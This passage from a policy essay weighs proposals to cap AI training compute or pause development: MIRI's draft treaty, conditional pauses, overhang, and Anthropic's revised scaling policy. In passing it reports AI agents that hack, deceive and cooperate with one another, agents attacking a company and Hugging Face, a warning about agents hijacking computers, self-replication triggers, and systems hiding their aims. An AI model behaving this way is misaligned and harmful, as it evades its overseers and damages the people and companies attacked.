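If research continued freely, governments would have to keep lowering the cap. To hold capability at the level that 10^24 FLOP achieves today, they would need a cap of about 4 × 10^21 FLOP after five years if training efficiency tripled each year, or 10^19 FLOP if it rose tenfold each year. A single H100 chip can perform 10^19 FLOP in under three hours. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers, and think it would be wrong to try.

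Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of progress at the threefold rate. Another such invention could make a cap obsolete before regulators noticed. An approach other than deep learning might need far less compute from the start.

MIRI's draft lets developers use only approved methods in any training run above 10^22 FLOP. The restricted methods include ways of selecting and generating training data, which matters if Epoch AI is right that data drives much of the progress. PauseAI suggests considering limits on publishing more efficient training algorithms, and even on improving computer hardware.

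The head of the draft's technical body could lower the cap immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both the United States and China approved it. Inspectors would verify compliance by tracking chips, checking what owners run on them and interviewing researchers.

### Is compute still a good stand-in for capability?

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025), which has a co-author from PauseAI, calls compute a "pragmatic, albeit indirect, proxy" for risk. This proxy has become more indirect as developers rely more on post-training and on letting models reason for longer before they answer. Epoch AI cites an estimate that early reasoning models brought roughly a tenfold gain in efficiency on some science and mathematics tests.

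MIRI's draft counts post-training towards its limits but does not limit how long people run an existing model. Barnett notes that a model trained on 10,000 or 100,000 chips can run on only a few. But he argues that if a model needs a lot of computation to reason its way to dangerous results, only large clusters could supply that computation, and inspectors would already be monitoring those.

That reply fails if dangerous work is cheap. Scher mentions a study in which AI models developed working cyberattacks for about $24 each, and nobody would need a monitored data centre to do that. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their plan may depend too heavily on current methods of developing AI, but say it would probably be sufficient if governments adopted it soon.

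Al Ramiah and colleagues propose using broad capability tests to keep the cap up to date. Whenever a model reached a given score with less compute than earlier models needed, regulators would lower the cap. The tests would only have to compare models, which they do fairly well, rather than detect danger. But regulators could react only after someone had trained the more efficient model, so the cap would still need a margin.

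### Could danger lie far below any cap?

A LessWrong reader suspected that 10^20 FLOP might be enough for superintelligence. This is implausible with known methods, because developers have trained many models with far more compute. According to Scher and colleagues, even models trained with around 10^22 FLOP have so far appeared innocuous. The reader's worry must therefore be about untried methods, and only limits on research could address it.

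A cap would still block the leading companies' current route, which is to train ever larger models. It would lower the overall risk unless it drove enough researchers to look for a route that needs less compute and that they would otherwise have missed. That possibility is another reason MIRI does not propose a cap by itself.

### Why go below existing legal thresholds?

Another reader told MIRI that governments might dismiss its cap because current law does not treat such small models as frontier models. The cap is a tenth of the European threshold and a hundredth of the Californian one. The reader thought politicians had chosen those thresholds for feasibility rather than safety, and MIRI replied that it had focused on the safety analysis.

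The European and Californian thresholds determine which developers have extra duties, and developers may lawfully exceed them, so the comparison is less damaging than it looks. A law that only requires safety work or disclosure can have a high threshold even if some models below it are unsafe, whereas a cap has to be low enough that the risk from any model trained below it is tolerable. But a prohibition burdens developers much more than a reporting duty does, so governments would reasonably ask for stronger evidence before accepting one.

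MIRI says it is not committed to its specific numbers. A negotiator could accept its reasoning but arrive at a cap of 10^25 FLOP by expecting a shorter delay and slower progress. After one year of threefold progress, a run of that size would be equivalent to a run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP today, less than a third of what the largest runs have probably used.

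## Would it be better to stop later, with stronger models to study?

A cap on training compute also limits what safety researchers can study. Some people who fear superintelligence therefore want to stop later than MIRI does. They expect governments and companies to hold AI back for a few years at most, and they want that pause to come when models are nearly dangerous.

Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, reached this view reluctantly. In *We're Not Ready* (2023), he put the risk of a world run by misaligned AI between 10% and 90% if developers built very advanced AI soon. He would have preferred an immediate worldwide pause that included work on chips and algorithms, but he did not expect one, so he backed conditional pauses instead. He disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity,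 defends a similar position in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026).

### A pause as a limited resource

Carlsmith thinks a large coalition of states could use controls on computing to prevent a catastrophe for at least a few years, and perhaps much longer. He doubts the controls would work for decades, mainly because algorithms would keep improving. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months, a secret project with a tenth of a paused leader's compute would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. Elections could also bring in governments that no longer wanted the agreement.

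Suppose that a pause lasts three years whenever it starts, and that superintelligence built without further safety research would have a 40% chance of killing everyone. Suppose also that each year of research on today's models removes 20% of the remaining risk, compared with 35% for the next generation and 50% for the one after that. But each generation that developers add before pausing might cross the danger threshold or leave them unable to stop. The last three columns show the total risk for different chances of that happening.

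| When the pause starts | Risk left after three years of research | Total risk at 5% per generation | At 10% | At 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| After one generation | 11% | 15% | 20% | 29% |
| After two generations | 5% | 14% | 23% | 39% |

If each step has a 5% chance of going too far, it is best to wait two generations before stopping. At 10%, waiting one generation makes almost no difference, and at 20% it is best to stop now. The figures are only illustrative, but they show that the risk depends heavily on the length of the pause. If a halt could last ten years, research with today's models alone would cut the risk from 40% to about 4%, lower than anything in the table.

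Karnofsky and Carlsmith both imagine advancing in stages, not one pause followed by an unrestricted race. Karnofsky would end a pause once researchers knew how to go somewhat further with negligible risk of catastrophe, then pause again before going beyond that. He thought this series of small advances and pauses might take decades. Carlsmith wants a safety check at each new level, with standards that developers can meet. He would let officials adjust those standards if unapproved projects were catching up.

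### What would stronger models add?

Researchers can't study a failure that no existing model can exhibit. Amodei now gives this as a reason for having rejected the 2023 pause letter, Brittney Ball reports in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (2026). Models at that time could not act as coherent agents, deceive people or carry out cyberattacks. He compares studying their alignment to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria.

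Stronger models could also do some of the alignment research. Carlsmith considers this one of the main uses of a pause, because human researchers are scarce and slow. If a cap kept AI too weak to help them, their work might take far longer than any agreement would last.

Waiting might even produce a longer pause, because more people should be willing to stop, and to stay stopped, as evidence of danger accumulates. A conditional pause is also easier to agree to, since nobody has to stop anything they are already doing. Karnofsky hoped it would attract people who thought the risks were remote, people who expected safety research to keep up, and people who worried more about foreign competition. They could all accept that some test result would justify stopping, without agreeing on how likely that result was. He stressed that agreeing on some conditions for a pause did not rule out others.

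Some supporters proposed specific triggers, such as requiring developers to stop when an AI agent can complete 80% of the subtasks needed to copy itself and survive on its own, succeeding at each 80% of the time. Regulators worried about stopping too late could choose a lower figure, and the less they trusted the tests, the lower it would have to be. A trigger so low that existing models already meet it would amount to an early halt.

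The case for waiting has changed since 2023 because researchers now have agents that hack, deceive and cooperate with one another. A halt today would leave them with much better material to study than a halt at GPT-4 would have. Amodei calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight", according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. If he is right, researchers could use a pause well without first building anything stronger. Supporters of waiting can answer that the next generation would teach researchers even more, but they could say the same about every generation. To avoid postponing the pause forever, they have to say in advance which model will be good enough.

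Some supporters of a conditional pause also expected AI progress to be slower by the time the pause took effect, which would have made stopping and restarting safer. But progress on Epoch AI's index has been faster since April 2024 than before.

### Would safety research stall?

Opponents of the 2023 letter pointed out that before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, safety researchers had no general-purpose model to experiment on, so they mostly worked on theory or small artificial problems. MIRI, which led much of the theoretical work, has since said that its efforts failed. Later methods, such as training models on human ratings, came from experiments on real systems. Those methods also made the models more useful, which suggests that safety and capability are hard to advance separately.

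After an early halt, researchers would still have stronger models to study than they had in 2019, because MIRI's draft leaves existing models in use. They could spend years looking inside these models, testing monitors on them and finding out why some agents break rules. Some of the optimism of 2023 also looks mistaken now. One opponent of a pause found it hard to imagine GPT-4 being much better aligned, but in July 2026 hundreds of more capable agents attacked a company nobody had told them to attack.

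The draft would still slow some safety work, because it restricts research on training methods and limits the compute for experiments. When MIRI researchers presented the draft on LessWrong in 2025, one critic objected that they cared too much about how many years were available. Safety research also needs money, talented people, compute and capable AI assistants, and a ban on AI research would reduce several of these. Another reader replied that a safety team short of compute could ask the international body for more. Independent researchers would check the request, and the body could build a data centre if necessary. That might work for an occasional large experiment, but it would suit everyday research badly, because researchers often learn what to try next from a long series of quick failures.

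### Overhang

An overhang is hardware or methods accumulated during a pause that allow a sudden jump in capability when the pause ends. Critics of the 2023 proposals calculated that if the computing power a dollar buys keeps doubling every two and a half years, a dollar will buy 16 times as much after ten years and 256 times as much after twenty. Developers who resumed training at full scale would then skip the intermediate models, from which they might have learned how to handle the stronger ones.

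Cheaper computing alone would not cause a very large jump. The training compute of the largest models has been growing about fivefold a year, so a 16-fold increase equals less than two years of ordinary growth. The number of chips may matter more, because the world's stock of AI chips has been growing 3.3-fold a year and at that rate would be 36 times as large after three years. A halt would reduce demand for new chips, but companies would still want them to run existing models.

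Karnofsky worried most about a ban on large training runs that left everything else alone. If developers kept improving algorithms, post-training and hardware, he thought progress could be extraordinarily fast after the ban ended. MIRI's draft agreement addresses most of this problem by restricting research and requiring inspections. Its governing council could also raise the cap gradually. These protections work only while governments remain in control. If the agreement collapsed, developers could use all the accumulated hardware at once.

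A later pause would not avoid the problem, because the world would have more chips by then and AI might be doing much of the research on algorithms. Even a short pause could then build up a large overhang, unless it also stopped that research.

### Would careless developers take the lead?

If only some countries paused, researchers could move to the others, and the least cautious would have the most reason to go. If inspectors could not enforce the rules, dishonest developers could continue after honest ones had stopped. Karnofsky therefore judged partial pauses case by case. He thought an American law against training runs larger than existing ones would probably do good if it had broad public support and was meant to last until scientists could convincingly limit the risks. He expected this to hold even if enforcement was weak at first and other countries had not joined, because the law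 would show the world how seriously the United States took the danger. He opposed a poorly enforced executive order that the next president would probably cancel. He had little confidence in either judgement.

The pause in the American bill to ban superintelligence only partly fits his description, because it could end before scientists know how to limit the risks.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) makes the common comparison between this competition and a prisoner's dilemma. Carlsmith thinks the United States and China may instead be in something closer to a coordination game, which is more hopeful. In his example, a country faces a 50% chance of extinction if it builds superintelligence first and a 60% chance if its rival does, so it should race if it expects its rival to race. If neither races, the chance falls to 10%, so a country that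 expects its rival to hold back should do the same, because racing would raise its own risk of extinction by 40 percentage points.

This appeal to shared fear works only if both governments believe something like those numbers. But Carlsmith is right that assuming the worst about a rival can bring it about. If Washington prepares to race because it expects Beijing to, Beijing has more reason to race.

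### Could a halt become permanent?

Some temporary bans on research and technology have ended quickly, including the 1974 moratorium on combining DNA from different organisms, but others have led to lasting restrictions. A 1958 moratorium on nuclear tests above ground led to a treaty in 1963. Germany's three-month suspension of nuclear power after the 2011 Fukushima accident became part of a permanent phase-out. In 2023, one opponent of a long pause estimated a 10% to 50% chance of open-ended legal restrictions that would delay the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years.

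A halt on AI could be particularly hard to lift. If developers must prove that a new system is safe, they may never succeed, because the system might be hiding its aims. The overhang would also grow each year, which would make restarting look more dangerous, and governments would need to watch smaller and smaller projects. One estimate based on the human brain suggests that 10^24 FLOP, the size of MIRI's cap, might eventually be enough to train human-level AI. Carlsmith finds the surveillance needed to stop research on algorithms much more frightening than controls on chips.

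He also objects to advocates who would keep a halt in place until someone offers a formal proof of safety or almost everyone agrees. He would continue it only while the reduction in AI risk from another year outweighed the added deaths and other dangers. He thinks a halt could easily pass that test for several years but might not for decades.

The fear that a halt will last forever is hard to reconcile with the fear that it will soon collapse. Under MIRI's draft, collapse is more likely, because the United States and China would both have to agree to lift the limits, but either could withdraw on its own with twelve months' notice. The halt could last indefinitely only if neither country ever wanted to build superintelligence badly enough to withdraw.

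### MIRI's long halt and the way out of it

MIRI wants an agreement that can last for decades because nobody knows how hard alignment is. Scher and colleagues add that even if researchers solved alignment quickly, governments would need years to prepare for mass unemployment, misuse of AI and dangerous concentrations of power. World leaders could choose a shorter halt if they later judged that enough.

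Yudkowsky and Soares would use the time to make people more intelligent and then have those people try to align a superintelligence, which they doubt even today's most brilliant people could do. Carlsmith expects this approach to take well over a decade if it relies on biology, since someone would have to develop the methods, create the people and wait for them to do the research. Copying a human brain into a computer might eventually be faster, but he thinks this is still far off and cites an estimate that fewer than 500 people work on it directly.

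The LessWrong critic agreed that the world might need decades, but not that it certainly would. He preferred a controlled takeoff, in which governments set the pace and let AI advance in steps. Researchers would build the most capable systems they could safely control and use them to study alignment. He had joined several war games in which such agreements often broke down, so he wanted to make good use of whatever time an agreement provided. He also thought thirty years of standstill followed by a sudden takeoff would be worse than a gradual advance.

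One of the plan's defenders replied that a government able to enforce a halt could also choose a gradual advance afterwards. That is true if the government still has control when the halt ends. The critic also complained that MIRI had no plan for ending the halt. The defender answered that the governing body could relax the rules when developers presented credible evidence of safety, and that people who know more should settle the details later. The critic replied that the two plans would then be nearly the same.

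They would still disagree about what evidence was good enough. The critic would accept a convincing argument that developers could prevent a system from doing serious harm, even if nobody had shown that the system shared human aims. Skeptics of his plan think an AI capable of the hardest safety research would already be too dangerous to control in this way.

Carlsmith argues that the need to inspect companies' methods would be an international obstacle to both plans. Within one country, a company could show its methods to a neutral regulator, which would approve the next model without telling competitors how it worked. Internationally, an American company might have to show its most valuable secrets to a body with Chinese staff, and a Chinese company would have the same problem with American staff. Leaks would also help illegal projects, which would shorten the time a pause could last. A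 ban on large training runs avoids this problem until someone wants to lift the ban.

### Could anyone stop just in time?

Krueger rejects waiting because people would have to know where the danger begins, stop before they reached it, and prevent anyone from taking away their ability to stop in the meantime. He is not optimistic about any of the three. In the table above, waiting for one more generation is worthwhile only if the chance of failing at any of them is below about 11%.

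Carlsmith himself gives another reason to stop early. As AI spreads, more people may be able to make biological weapons, and defences may not improve fast enough. A later pause could therefore take place in a more dangerous world.

Supporters of a conditional pause could best answer Krueger by pointing to a company that promised to stop under certain conditions and then did. The most prominent promises were responsible scaling policies, in which a company states the safeguards it needs before developing more capable models. Anthropic's 2023 policy committed it to pause if a model reached a defined level of danger and the required safeguards were not ready. One reader of Karnofsky's essay considered these conditions very clear, while another noted that the policy did not say how long a pause would last or what would end it.

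Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and dropped the pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The original pledge depended only on danger and safeguards. Because the new policy also depends on the competition, it constrains the company least when the race is closest and developers have the strongest reason to cut corners.

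A reasonable argument for the change is that if Anthropic stopped alone while others were equally advanced, someone else would soon build the model it had refused to build, perhaps with weaker safeguards. Carlsmith calls the alternative "burning a lead", in which a company ahead of its rivals works on safety for only as long as its lead lasts. But Anthropic already had competitors in 2023, and a promise that no longer applies once they catch up offers little protection in the situation it was meant for.

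When models have crossed a threshold, companies have mostly added safeguards, as OpenAI did before releasing Astra. Companies did pause some training in 2026, but only for weeks, and usually after something had gone wrong.

This record counts heavily against voluntary promises and much less against a law. Karnofsky never thought company policies would be enough. He saw them as a first draft of regulation, which he expected to be stricter, and he feared that governments might copy them instead. The British bill would let the Home Secretary stop a developer whether or not it was ahead of its rivals. Nobody has yet tested whether a minister would use such a power against a successful company at home, or how much it would achieve while foreign companies carried on.

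### Building the brakes first

An intermediate position is to build the means of slowing AI down now and decide later when to use them. Fortune (2026) reports that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI laboratory, signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement published on 28 July. They warn that automated research could make AI advance faster than people can understand or control it. They ask the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing frontier AI, but they do not ask anyone to slow down yet.

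According to a count reprinted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the statement's signatories included nearly 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it. Dean Ball, who had criticised the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence because nobody had explained how a ban would work, signed this one as an employee of OpenAI. He did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, but thought it would be negligent not to have a plan for one.

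The statement directly addresses Krueger's third condition, the ability to stop, because the tools it calls for would shorten the stopping lag. They would also help someone who wanted a halt tomorrow. But the statement does not specify what evidence should lead governments to use these tools, so it leaves his other two conditions unmet.

Soares thought the statement was decent by the standards of 2024 but still played down the danger. He argued that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a very large chance of collapsing, the authorities would close it at once, not start by saying that it could greatly improve people's journeys. Mowshowitz agreed that the wording was soft but defended it, because a blunter statement would have attracted fewer signatures.

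His own reaction to the attack on Hugging Face supports the idea that evidence can make people willing to act. Before the attack, he would have called a general slowdown premature, partly because the tools for one were so poor. Afterwards, he thought OpenAI in particular might need to stop and fix severe problems with its models. Axios reported that Altman, who had favoured rapid progress, also said after the attack that the world might have to pace AI development to give society time to prepare.

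In his September essay, Amodei went further than the July statement and called for slower progress now. His plan, as The Indian Express describes it, has three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators access similar to its employees'. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law stood in the way. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with the rest of the world. Training would continue throughout, but Amodei believes that even an extra year or two before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used it to improve alignment.

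His plan fits his own forecast poorly. He warned that within six to twelve months, misaligned agents might be able to build lasting networks of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Outside evaluators could start work in that time, but an agreement with China would probably take longer. He also wants to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China so that it does not overtake the United States during a slowdown. These controls might protect the lead that gives American companies time to slow down, but they might also persuade Chinese officials that the slowdown is meant to keep China behind, which would make his third step harder.

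The July statement may lose its broad support if it comes to a decision to slow or stop AI development. One signatory from OpenAI wrote that the world might urgently need a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban on AI development. Another OpenAI signatory opposed stopping and promised to fight a permanent pause.
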